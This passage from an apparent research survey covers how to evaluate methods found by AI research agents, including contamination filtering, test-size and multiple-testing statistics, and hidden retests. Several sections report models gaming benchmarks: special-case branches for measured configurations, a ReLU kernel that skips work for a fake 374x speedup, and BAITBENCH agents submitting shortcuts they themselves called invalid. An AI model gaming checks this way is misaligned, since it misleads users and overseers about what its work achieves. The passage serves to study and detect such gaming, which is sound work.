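An agent that collects training data can bring in the test molecules without realising it, because public chemistry databases often copy from one another. The evaluators therefore ran every outside file through a filter that the agents could not bypass:

1. It converted each molecule to a standard form and removed any that also appeared in the training, validation or test data. This catches different salts of the same drug, which a comparison of the written formulas would miss.
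2. It rejected the whole file if the file contained more than 5% of an endpoint's test molecules, since an overlap that large suggests that the file and the benchmark share a source.
3. It removed molecules that were at least 0.9 similar to any test molecule, on a scale where 1 means that their structural fingerprints match.

The filter used the structures of the test molecules but not their measured properties. It rejected three files. A collection of human drug measurements contained 88% of the test molecules for half-life and 89% of those for how widely a drug spreads through the body. A set of tests for DNA damage contained 64% of the corresponding test molecules. With these files, a model could have scored well by looking up the answers.

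Eighteen sources passed, adding 1,666 training examples. A table from the US Food and Drug Administration produced the 17% gain on the CYP2C9 endpoint, and other records from the agency improved the half-life score by 8%. The sources that preceded the loss on Polaris had passed the same filter. The filter can show that a file doesn't contain the test molecules, but not that its measurements are comparable with the benchmark's.

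### Comparison with ordinary AutoML

The model search on Polaris had the largest test gain, 0.042. To see whether an agent was necessary, the researchers gave a standard AutoML program, FLAML, the same features, data split, family of models and number of trials. FLAML's test gain was 0.006 with the baseline's method of rescaling the target values and 0.010 without it.

The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because its method averaged the predictions of several models trained from different random seeds, while FLAML returned a single model. Averaging usually makes predictions more stable, and a person could easily add it to FLAML's result. On the endpoint where the agent gained most, FLAML nearly matched it, with a correlation of 0.732 against 0.737. Much of the difference came from solubility, where FLAML's choice did worse than the baseline. The control shows that the agent found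 a better method than FLAML in the same number of trials, but not how much of the advantage would remain if both used averaging.

### When validation scores predict the test

In the materials study, Ning and colleagues, largely the same group, gave the agent a steadier validation score. The agent made 701 attempts to predict ten properties of materials, such as stiffness. The system scored each attempt on five splits of the training data and returned the average, whereas the molecular study used a single split.

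The researchers then tested all the frozen alternatives, including the baseline, to see whether the one with the best validation score also did best on the test. It did for nine of the ten properties, compared with 2.3 expected by chance. For the exception, which had only 128 test cases, the new method reduced validation error from 42.85 to 38.79 but was slightly worse than the baseline on the test (26.11 against 25.53). One type of change also produced an average gain of 1.4% in validation but a loss of 3.0% on the test.

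Averaging over five splits may explain the better agreement, but the two studies used different agents and data. Picking the best of four or five options is also easier than predicting the size of its gain.

A small search in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a validation score can mislead. The paper measures the speed of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Full tests are expensive, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to choose 32 of the 107 tasks that would predict a model's score on all of them. The agent had results from six models. The system fitted each candidate method on five models and predicted the sixth, repeated this until each model had been left out once, and returned the average error.

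The validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 over 34 candidate methods, but on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Leaving out one model at a time gave little protection against overfitting, because the agent kept revising its method in response to the combined result and six models provide very few numbers to fit. One withheld model is a small test, but it was enough to show that the 0.01 error was unreliable.

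### How many items the test needs

The test has to be large enough to distinguish the claimed gain from luck. When two methods answer the same items, only the items on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree in this way on a share d of n items, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(d / n)

If a new method and a baseline disagree on 10% of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the new method alone is right on 60 items and the baseline alone on 40, the gain is 2 points, or two standard errors. On 4,000 items the standard error is half a point, so the same gain is four standard errors. If each method had answered a different set of 1,000 items, with accuracies near 80%, the standard error would be almost 1.8 points.

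A test on which the expected gain is just two standard errors is still a gamble. Chance moves the measured gain up or down, so a method with a true gain of 2 points would miss the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors about half the time. To detect a true gain δ with 80% probability, a formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, requires about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

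| True gain | Methods disagree on 5% of items | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 items | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Halving the gain that a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of items it needs. Testing a small change to an existing method takes fewer items than testing a completely different method with the same gain, because the small change alters fewer answers.

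Many tests are much smaller than this. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines methods for choosing which video frames a model sees before it answers questions. With 200 questions, the smallest gains that four such comparisons could reliably detect were 8.3 to 10.4 points, but the gains reported for these methods are between 1 and 5 points.

A small test can also make a failure look more conclusive than it is. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), agents used 45 programming tasks to rewrite the harness around a language model. The researchers then used ten more tasks to select a version and another 34 to test it. In four comparisons, the test score changed by 1.2, 0.0, −1.4 and 0.0 points. If the old and new harnesses produced different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, the standard error with one run per task would be 7.7 points. These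 results are good evidence against a very large gain, but the test could easily have missed a gain of five points.

Repeating the runs reduces only some of the noise in a score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise in a model's answers to a given question. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the second kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, a typical comparison between two models needs a difference of about 8 points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging. Similarly, Jain and Linares report an average over new seeds, which reduces the effect of luck in training but not in the choice of test cases.

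These calculations assume that the items are independent. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were too small for even this test to detect reliably. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six.

### Twenty methods and second attempts

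A developer who runs 20 separate searches may end up with 20 frozen methods to test. Suppose none of them is better than the baseline and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. On average one will pass. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each method then has to pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%. The stricter threshold increases the number of items needed to detect a 2-point gain with 10% disagreement from 1,950 to about 3,700.

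The share of passes that are false also depends on how many of the methods work. If four of the 20 have a gain that the test detects 80% of the time, an uncorrected test will pass 3.2 good methods and 0.8 useless ones on average, so about a fifth of the passes will be false. If only one of the 20 works, more than half of the passes will be false.

A research agent may not know in advance how many methods it will test. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses a procedure called LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each success returns some, so the threshold tends to tighten during a run of failures. In one example, a result that would have passed at the 5% level fails because the threshold for that test is only about 0.25%, even after an earlier success has just raised the threshold. In a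 simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false when every test used the 5% level, compared with about 1% under LORD.

Sargsyan's design also gives each hypothesis its own portion of the hidden data, so that luck on one test doesn't carry over to the next, but this makes each test less precise. Dividing 4,000 items among 20 methods leaves 200 each, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points at 10% disagreement. For a developer who wants to find one good method, comparing the 20 on validation data and testing only the winner on all 4,000 hidden items uses the hidden data more efficiently.

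Developers may also revise a failed method and submit it again. A useless method tested at the 5% level has a 9.75% chance of passing at least once in two independent attempts, and about a 23% chance in five. The increase is smaller when a lightly revised method is scored on the same items, because much of the chance variation in its score is the same as in the original's, but its developers have also learned something about the hidden data from the first result.

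How much they have learned depends on what the custodian tells them. If the custodian says only "failed", they could have written down beforehand what they would submit next. The two attempts then count as two tests planned in advance, and holding each to the 2.5% level keeps the overall risk at 5%. An exact score could lead to many different revisions, so the same guarantee would need a much stricter threshold. The custodian can avoid the problem by using fresh items for the second attempt.

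Ning and colleagues used their test data a second time. The first results suggested that changes to the features and changes to the model helped with different properties, so the researchers combined the two frozen pieces of code and scored the combination on the same data. The average reduction in error on the six properties involved rose from 19.0% to 26.3%. Because they tried only one combination, they had little opportunity to select a lucky one. They also left it out of their main count of nine correct choices in ten, so that count reflects only the first scoring.

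### What a pass means

If a frozen method passes a large enough test, the gain probably holds on other data of the same kind. For the CYP2C9 endpoint, that means similar molecules measured in a similar way.

"The same kind" includes any shortcut that runs through the whole dataset, like the patterns that survived the harder maths and programming tests in the weak-to-strong experiment. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found another example in LiveMath, a mathematical reasoning benchmark. Several systems that automatically rewrite an agent's harness detected that one answer option was correct unusually often and built a preference for it into the harness. The pattern was in the search, validation and test sets, so the preference could raise the score on unseen problems.

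On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects, one rewritten harness got a perfect score on the search tasks without using the language model. It used fixed rules and a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually kept. New tasks from the same simulator would probably put objects in the same places, so the harness could also pass a once-only test on them. Its score would be correct for that simulator but would not show whether the language model had become better at finding things.

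## Retesting under new conditions of the same task

An evaluator can expose a method like the ALFWorld harness only by changing something the method relies on. The smallest such change keeps the task but moves its size, a parameter or its data distribution to a setting on which the agent never received a score.

### One hidden configuration per task

Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) suit this kind of retest because one program has to work at many problem sizes and its speed is easy to measure. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating waves, written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Gallego's later paper, which also contains the mathematical attack on scoring servers, added Metal-ZK, a suite of twelve cryptography tasks, and analysed both suites. Each task has three configurations that are measured during the search and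 one that is hidden until afterwards. The Fourier transform task, for example, uses cubes with 32, 64 and 128 points per side during the search and a cube with 256 afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, mostly for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model read the task description, the best program so far and the results of its last attempt, then wrote a new version. The system ran this version on the three measured configurations and kept it only if it beat the best score so far. The score was

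S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

where each f is the program's speed on one configuration as a fraction of the hardware's limit. A wrong answer on any of the three made the score zero. After the last round, the system ran the final program on the hidden configuration, and the model never saw that result. No prompt asked the models to game the test, and the Metal-ZK descriptions required programs to work for general parameters.

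Gallego counts a search as a win if the final program is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations. Of 65 searches, 53 were wins. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not transfer, meaning the program gave wrong results on the hidden configuration or fell short of a 1.05-times speedup there. The share was similar in both suites, with 9 of 32 wins in Metal-ZK and 7 of 21 in Metal-Sci.

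### Why the gains disappeared

A language model graded each failure by its cause, citing the code or measurements responsible, and Gallego reviewed the grades. Grade C applies to programs that passed for the wrong reason.

| Grade | What the program did | Example | Speedup, measured | Speedup, hidden | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran fast on the measured case and neglected the others | Opus 4.7, proof step | 8.14 | 0.90 | 9 failures |
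| B | Gave wrong results in code the search never ran | Opus 4.7, random sampler | 10.6 | Wrong | 2 failures |
| C | Contained a branch for a hidden case that the description disclosed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 | 4 passes |
| D | Suited the size or distribution of the measured data | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 | 3 failures |
| Benign | Had no room to improve on the hidden case | Opus 4.7, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 | 2 failures |

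The grade A example is one step of a cryptographic proof, in which a parameter d sets how many tables of numbers the program multiplies together. Every measured configuration had d = 2. Opus wrote a fast routine for that value and left a slower general one for everything else. The hidden configuration had d = 3 and used arithmetic modulo a different prime, so it ran on the general routine, at 0.90 times the speed of the starting program.

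GPT-5.5 did much the same with the Fourier transform. Its program had fast routines for sides of 32, 64 and 128, which made it 2.95 times as fast as the starting program. For any other size, it computed each output directly from all the inputs. On a side of 256, this takes 256 multiplications per output, while the starting program uses eight short stages, so the new program does roughly 32 times as much arithmetic. Its speed fell to 0.23 times that of the starting program.

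In another grade A program, which had no special branch, Opus had sped up a multiplication routine by giving it a small lookup table. The measured configurations used the routine three times in each thread, but the hidden one used it fifteen times, and the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest memory. The speedup fell from 2.10 to 0.34.

The sampler in grade B draws random points in d dimensions. Opus wrote separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimensional one for all other values of d. The hidden value of d was 24, so the program processed 32 numbers per point when only 24 existed, and the spread of its samples was far from correct. A user who had only the measured results would have seen a tenfold speedup and no errors.

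The grade D task adds points to buckets. In the measured data, the points were spread evenly, so Gemini assigned one worker to each bucket. In the hidden data, a single bucket received about 38% of the points, and the other workers had to wait for the one handling it. Opus's program had a similar weakness. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which is still above the threshold, so it counts as a successful transfer.

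In the benign case, Opus's gain came from the smallest wave grid. On the hidden grid, the starting program already ran at about 97% of the hardware's limit, so no program could have been much faster.

Many gains remained after the conditions changed substantially. On another cryptographic task, Opus's program was 2.70 times as fast on the measured configurations and 2.71 times as fast with a different elliptic curve. The program read the curve's parameters from its input and had no special case for any of them.

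### When the description gives the hidden case away

Three Metal-ZK descriptions disclosed the hidden configuration by mistake. The one for the hash function included the variant used in the hidden test, SHAKE128, and its settings. Gemini wrote a branch for those settings, so its speedup of 15.7 on the hidden test shows only that it could prepare for a case it had been told about.

Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure, using one search per model for each version. With the disclosure, four of the nine final programs contained a branch for the hidden case. Without it, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such a branch. GPT-5.5 did write one on a different task without any hint, because the hidden value, 32 bytes, is a standard digest length. It had also tuned the other lengths, and its program was 20.8 times as fast on the hidden test.

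The effect on the test results is less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed with the disclosure and eight without it. Gallego stresses a lattice cryptography task where GPT-5.5's hidden speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the disclosure was removed. But on the same task, Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong result to 2.29. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure leads models to write special branches, but with one search per condition, it can't show how much disclosure raises hidden scores.

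Writing separate code for several values isn't necessarily a fault. GPT-5.5's sampler had versions for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions and a general routine for the rest, and it ran 18.6 times as fast as the starting program on the hidden value of 24. But 24 is an obvious guess between 16 and 32. The program is fast and correct at 24, but this test doesn't show whether it would be equally fast at 23, which the general routine would handle.

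### Choosing a condition that is hard to guess

Gallego mainly advises keeping the test condition secret and choosing it from a range too large to list. If a program has special code for L values, and each value has at most a probability p of being chosen, the chance that the program covers the chosen value is at most L × p. Cryptographic standards use only a few moduli, so special code for three of them could cover most of the likely choices. If the evaluator draws a size from 100,000 equally likely ones, special code for three sizes has a 0.003% chance of covering it.

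Gallego recommends retesting at unusual sizes. In two of the physics simulations, GPT-5.5 had written special code for grids whose sides were powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. Hidden tests with sides of 192 and 1,536 exposed this, whereas a side of 512 might have matched another of the model's guesses. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, found that unusual sizes also help in tests of correctness. One faulty program passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at awkward sizes, such as 3 instead of 256. Sarkar planted the faults, so the study doesn't measure how often models make these mistakes.

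Retesting with a new input size can also miss a shortcut. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. When the input had the shape used in the test, the program returned it unchanged without doing any work, for a reported 374x speedup. It ran correct code for every other shape, so it would have passed a test that changed only the shape.

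Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the input shapes and changed the values, making them larger, smaller or negative. These hidden inputs alone affected the results on 11.6% of the 250 problems. They then had two language models review the 453 programs that still beat the standard software, and confirmed four more shortcuts. An evaluator who can run several hidden tests should change the size in one, the values in another, and both in a third.

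A wide choice of hidden values doesn't prevent every failure. A program can still treat whole ranges of sizes differently, as in Gallego's attack with broad bands. It can also suit evenly distributed data without checking any parameter, and changing the data's distribution is a better test for that.

Gallego also recommends measuring both speed and correctness on the hidden configuration, because eight of the nine grade A programs gave correct answers there but ran slower than the starting program. Rules in the prompt did little to prevent this. The description of the proof step forbade hard-coding parameter values, and Opus complied by writing a program that read d at run time and then branched on whether d was 2.

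Searching the code for such branches is an easy first check, but it would miss the program that ran out of fast memory. It would also miss the other grade B failure, in which Gemini's code for an untested prime contained a constant that was off by 5 in about nine billion.

### A shortcut planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* applies a similar retest to prediction from tables of data. Each of its three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. The tables have 50 numeric columns and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows, with 80% for training and 20% for the public test. Seven agents tried to improve their public score in a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch. The workspace contained the answers to the public test, but the instructions allowed the agents to use them only through the scoring script.

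In the first task, several rows come from the same source, such as one device. The value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where β·x is a weighted sum of the columns and b is an offset for the device, which the columns do not predict. Each device supplies four training rows and one public test row, so a model can estimate the offset from the training rows. The columns account for about 40% of the variance in y, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. Even a perfect model of the columns has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations of y. Averaging the device's four training values reduces this to √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5. The hidden test uses new devices, so there are no earlier values to average.

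In the second task, every public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer, while the hidden rows have none. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can be expected to exceed 50% on new data. But the smallest version has only 20 public test rows, so a high public score is easy to get by luck. The best of 100 independent guessing models would score about 78%.

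Two language models judged each run from its code, logs and scores. On average, they classed the final program in 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that it raised the score without achieving the intended goal. The table gives the rates by task and by whether the prompt prohibited such shortcuts.

| Agent | Shared devices | Near-copies | Coin flips | All tasks, no rule | All tasks, with rule |
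|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% | 62% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 21% | 21% |

Kimi's low rates are misleading, because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among those that did, the rate was 47%.

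The rule was that agents should not keep a gain that seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates or overlapping sources. It lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's apparent increase could have been due to chance. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote about the shortcuts. In pairs of runs where the agent used a shortcut both with and without the rule, it called the method invalid but submitted it anyway in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. In a smaller trial, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference.

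The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100-row tables to 47.9% with 100,000-row tables, though it did not fall on the shared-device task. The researchers suggest that more data makes an honest solution easier to find. At 100 rows, the first two tasks have only 20 devices or 20 groups of near-copies, too few for an honest agent to estimate 50 weights reliably.

The judges' instructions also counted programs that reached the same gap between public and hidden scores through ordinary optimisation, so the 57.1% should not be read as a rate of deliberate cheating. On the near-copies task, a standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would use the copies even if the agent had never noticed them. Still, in 59% of the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity. The hidden test exposes the false gain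 in either case, but only the agent's notes and code can help show whether the agent knew about the shortcut.

### Reading a transfer rate

Gallego's 30% likewise combines failures with different causes. Two of the 16 failures reflect the hardware's limit and are not evidence against the programs, while four of the 37 passes came from branches written for a disclosed case. Grades A, B and C together include 15 programs that depended on a particular configuration, or 28% of the wins. This is close to 30% but covers a different set of programs.

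Timing noise may explain some of the failures. In two Metal-Sci searches on a heat-flow task, no candidate beat the starting program, so the starting program was also the final one. The hidden test still measured it at 0.86 and 0.82 times its own speed. Five of the seven Metal-Sci failures had hidden speedups between 0.88 and 1.01, close enough to 1 that noise could have decided some of them. The Metal-ZK timings were steadier, with repeated scores varying by less than 1% on three of the four tasks that Gallego checked.

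The grades are uncertain too. A second language model, which did not see the first one's grades, agreed on 15 of 21 programs and attributed two of the three grade D failures to noise. Each result also comes from a single search. When Gallego repeated Opus's search on the proof step, the hidden speedup was again about 0.89, but the new program had no special routine for d = 2.

Gallego then varied the two parts of that hidden configuration separately and traced the loss to the new prime, for which Opus had left the original slow multiplication in place. This kind of follow-up would also have helped in the molecular study, where outside measurements were only one possible reason for the loss on Polaris. When a retest fails, changing one condition at a time can identify which condition the gain depended on.

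Reading the code can also reveal shortcuts, sometimes well enough that hidden tests add little. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the test answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model reading the results was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. In Gallego's study, however, the program that ran out of fast memory looked sound until someone ran it on the hidden configuration.

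Whether a failure counts against a method also depends on the claim being tested. Zhang and colleagues regard writing GPU code for particular shapes as legitimate, so their hidden tests keep the shapes unchanged. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform is almost three times as fast on the three measured sizes, and its poor result at 256 doesn't matter to someone who needs only those sizes. If the program sent every other size to the original code, its hidden speedup should rise from 0.23 to about 1. It would still fail Gallego's threshold of 1.05, but it would no longer make anything slower.

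## Retesting on new datasets, tasks and models

Gallego could retest a graphics program by running the same code at another size. Retesting a training method that an agent has invented takes more work, because someone has to apply it to a new problem, train a new model from scratch, and compare that model with one trained in the usual way. This is called fresh-task replication, and it tests the training method itself, whereas running an already trained model on new data tests only that model.

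Suppose an agent develops a loss function (the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training) and uses it to train a classifier on CIFAR-10. Testing the classifier on new photographs of the same ten classes would show whether its accuracy was genuine. The test would be much weaker evidence about the loss function, because the accuracy may come from a lucky starting point or from settings that happen to suit those classes. The classifier is useless on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but anyone can use the loss function to train a new classifier on that dataset. If the new classifier beats one trained there with a standard loss function, the agent's loss function may be useful to other people.

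### What to hold fixed

Most training methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that worked on the original problem and may be wrong for the next one. An evaluator can forbid changes, which tests whether the method works as delivered. Or the evaluator can allow new settings but no new parts, as Wen and colleagues did when they moved the weak-to-strong methods from chat to maths and code. This tests whether the idea works with suitable settings, which is how people normally use a training method. A method can pass with new settings and fail without them, so evaluators need to say whether they allowed them.

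The baseline should get as much tuning as the new method. A replicator might try 20 settings of the new method but run the baseline once with its defaults. A separate test set removes the bias from picking the best of 20 results, but the new method still benefits from the real improvement that tuning usually brings. The baseline might have improved just as much with the same tuning.

How different the new task should be from the old one depends on the claim. If the claim is that a loss function helps with small photographs, another collection of small photographs is a fair test, and a failure on speech recordings doesn't count against the claim. But a very similar task may allow the same shortcut as the original, as the harder programming problems did in the weak-to-strong experiment.

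### How many new tasks

Adding test items to one new dataset makes that measurement more precise, but it is still one dataset. Suppose a method's true gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ, and each measured gain also has a standard error of s. The standard error of the average gain over k new tasks is then

√((τ² + s²) / k)

With τ at 4 points, s at 2 points and five tasks, this is 2.0 points. Measuring each task perfectly would reduce it only to 1.8, while adding five tasks would reduce it to 1.4.

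A simpler summary is the number of tasks on which the method wins. A method no better than the baseline has an even chance of winning each task, so if the tasks are independent, it will win five out of five about 3% of the time. Showing that failures are rare takes many more tasks. After ten successes in ten tasks, a failure rate as high as 26% is compatible with the results at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 10% would take 29 successes in a row.

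Few retests of agents' methods come near that number. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist. In one project, agents designed an optimiser, a procedure that improves a solution by repeatedly trying variants of it. Each candidate learned its internal parameters on artificial mathematical functions. The system then ranked the candidates by how well they taught a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to move. The best candidate from each of four language models beat CMA-ES, a standard hand-designed optimiser, on Ant.

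After the search, Lange and colleagues ran three of the winners on seven other simulated robot tasks, with 16 new random seeds. The optimiser designed by Claude Opus 5 matched or beat CMA-ES on five of the seven and did worse on two. An optimiser with even odds of matching or beating CMA-ES on each task would do at least that well 23% of the time. The new optimiser may be useful, but this result doesn't establish that it is generally better than CMA-ES, and all seven tasks use the same physics simulator.

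The retest was necessary because the search had adapted to Ant. The winning optimiser contains a step called re-expansion that can't activate during the short training runs on artificial functions, so only the much longer Ant runs could have led the agent to keep it. Lange and colleagues recommend such transfer tests, provided researchers choose them before the search.

### DiscoGen and DiscoBench

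Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, made a retest part of every task. Their program, DiscoGen, covers 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification, language modelling and predicting the movement of traffic. In each area it divides a working training program into modules, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the network. A task specifies which modules the agent has to write, which datasets it can experiment on (the discovery datasets) and which datasets will test the result (the hidden datasets). It then runs as follows:

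1. DiscoGen builds a workspace that contains only the discovery datasets and a description of them.
2. The agent writes its modules, trains models on the discovery datasets and revises the modules in response to the scores.
3. After the agent has finished, DiscoGen creates the files for the hidden datasets. It overwrites everything except the modules that the agent was supposed to write.
4. It trains new models on the hidden datasets with the agent's modules and scores them.

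Creating the hidden part late prevents the agent from finding it in the workspace. Overwriting the other files undoes any change to the scoring code. An agent could still guess that a task with CIFAR-10 among its discovery datasets will use CIFAR-100 later, since both are well known.

DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion tasks. For an area with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying model, the number is

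6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 comes from three possible goals (a better score, less time or less energy) and two starting points (an empty module or a standard one). The agent has to write at least one of the m modules, which gives 2^m − 1 possible sets of modules to write. Each dataset can be used for discovery, for the hidden test or not at all, and the last factor counts the arrangements with at least one discovery dataset and at least one hidden dataset. Image classification has four modules and nine datasets, so it yields 1,679,400 tasks.

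This variety is useful for training agents but is a poor guide to how thoroughly DiscoGen can test one method. All 99 billion tasks draw on fewer than a hundred datasets and simulated environments. Continual learning, in which a model must learn new things without forgetting old ones, has only three datasets, so a method developed on one of them can be tested on at most two hidden ones.

DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks for comparing agents. Some hidden datasets are much closer to the discovery datasets than others. In one area, the model has to detect speech from brain recordings of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes, and the hidden datasets are recordings of the same person listening to later chapters. In another, the agent develops a forecasting method on methane and sulphur hexafluoride data, and DiscoGen tests it on carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide data. The discovery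 datasets for the image tasks include CIFAR-10, and the hidden datasets range from a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 to photographs of cars.

### Ratings on discovery and hidden data

Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models released in 2025, giving each the same simple agent and 24 hours per task. Each model attempted each task three times. The baseline was the original program with all its standard modules, which an agent could always have matched by writing those modules itself.

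Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so Goldie and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between two entrants, and the rating gap implies how often one should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Entrant | Attempts that produced a working method | Rating on discovery data (95% interval) | Rating on hidden data (95% interval) |
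|---|---|---|---|
| Standard modules | – | 1129 (1109 to 1150) | 1144 (1120 to 1166) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 (1013 to 1049) | 998 (974 to 1016) |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 (928 to 969) | 928 (909 to 951) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 (871 to 914) | 931 (911 to 955) |

The standard modules beat all three agents on both kinds of data. Their lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 grew from 98 points to 146, which raised their expected share of wins from 64% to 70%. Goldie and colleagues take the modules' relative improvement as a sign that the agents had overfitted to the discovery datasets.

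The table alone is weak evidence for this. Elo ratings are relative, and the four in each column average 1000, so a gain for the baseline has to appear as a loss for the agents. The baseline gained only 15 points, well within its interval, and GPT-OSS gained 39.

A second analysis gives stronger evidence. For most of the tasks with a single module to write, Goldie and colleagues kept running each agent until it had produced three working methods, so failed attempts no longer affected the ratings. The baseline of standard modules rose from 1080 on discovery data to 1153 on hidden data, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 1049 to 998. For both, the intervals on discovery and hidden data do not overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost as good as the baseline on discovery data, but the ratings imply it would lose about 71% of the time on hidden data.

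That drop could come from overfitting or from the choice of hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues reserved the datasets that take longest to run for the hidden tests, to save computing time, and the standard modules may have a bigger advantage on large problems. Running the same tasks with the discovery and hidden datasets swapped would help to separate the two explanations, and DiscoGen could generate the swapped tasks without new code.

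The individual results do give some evidence of overfitting. Some methods failed because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the discovery data. The paper also describes two methods that worked especially well on hidden data, one of them a network for simple video games that combines two standard designs. Neither had been the best on the discovery data, and the methods that were best there generally transferred poorly.

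### When discovery scores pick the wrong prompt

Goldie and colleagues then used DiscoGen to improve an agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent's prompt 30 times and received the scores of the agent's methods after each version. The 30 rounds used a single task in one condition and 5, 10 or 30 different tasks in the other three. The researchers rated the final prompt from each condition on DiscoBench, separately for the ten areas that had supplied the tuning tasks and for four that had not.

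| Tasks used for tuning | Same areas, discovery data | Same areas, hidden data | New areas, discovery data | New areas, hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

For the familiar areas, someone with only the discovery scores would have chosen the prompt tuned on five tasks. Its rating on hidden data was 89 points below that of the prompt tuned on 30 tasks, and the intervals (955 to 1002 and 1042 to 1093) do not overlap. For the new areas, the same person would have chosen the prompt tuned on ten tasks, but the hidden ratings are too close to show that this was a mistake.

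The evidence that discovery scores mislead is fairly strong for these particular prompts. It is weaker for the broader conclusion that tuning on more tasks produces better prompts. The hidden ratings rise steadily with the number of tasks, but there was only one prompt for each number, and the intervals don't account for the luck involved in writing it. The text of the prompts makes the broader conclusion more plausible, because the prompt tuned on a single task is mostly about scores in the video game Breakout, while the one tuned on 30 contains more general advice about research.

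### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) retested agents' methods on a new benchmark, a larger model and a different type of test. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten undesirable behaviours, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

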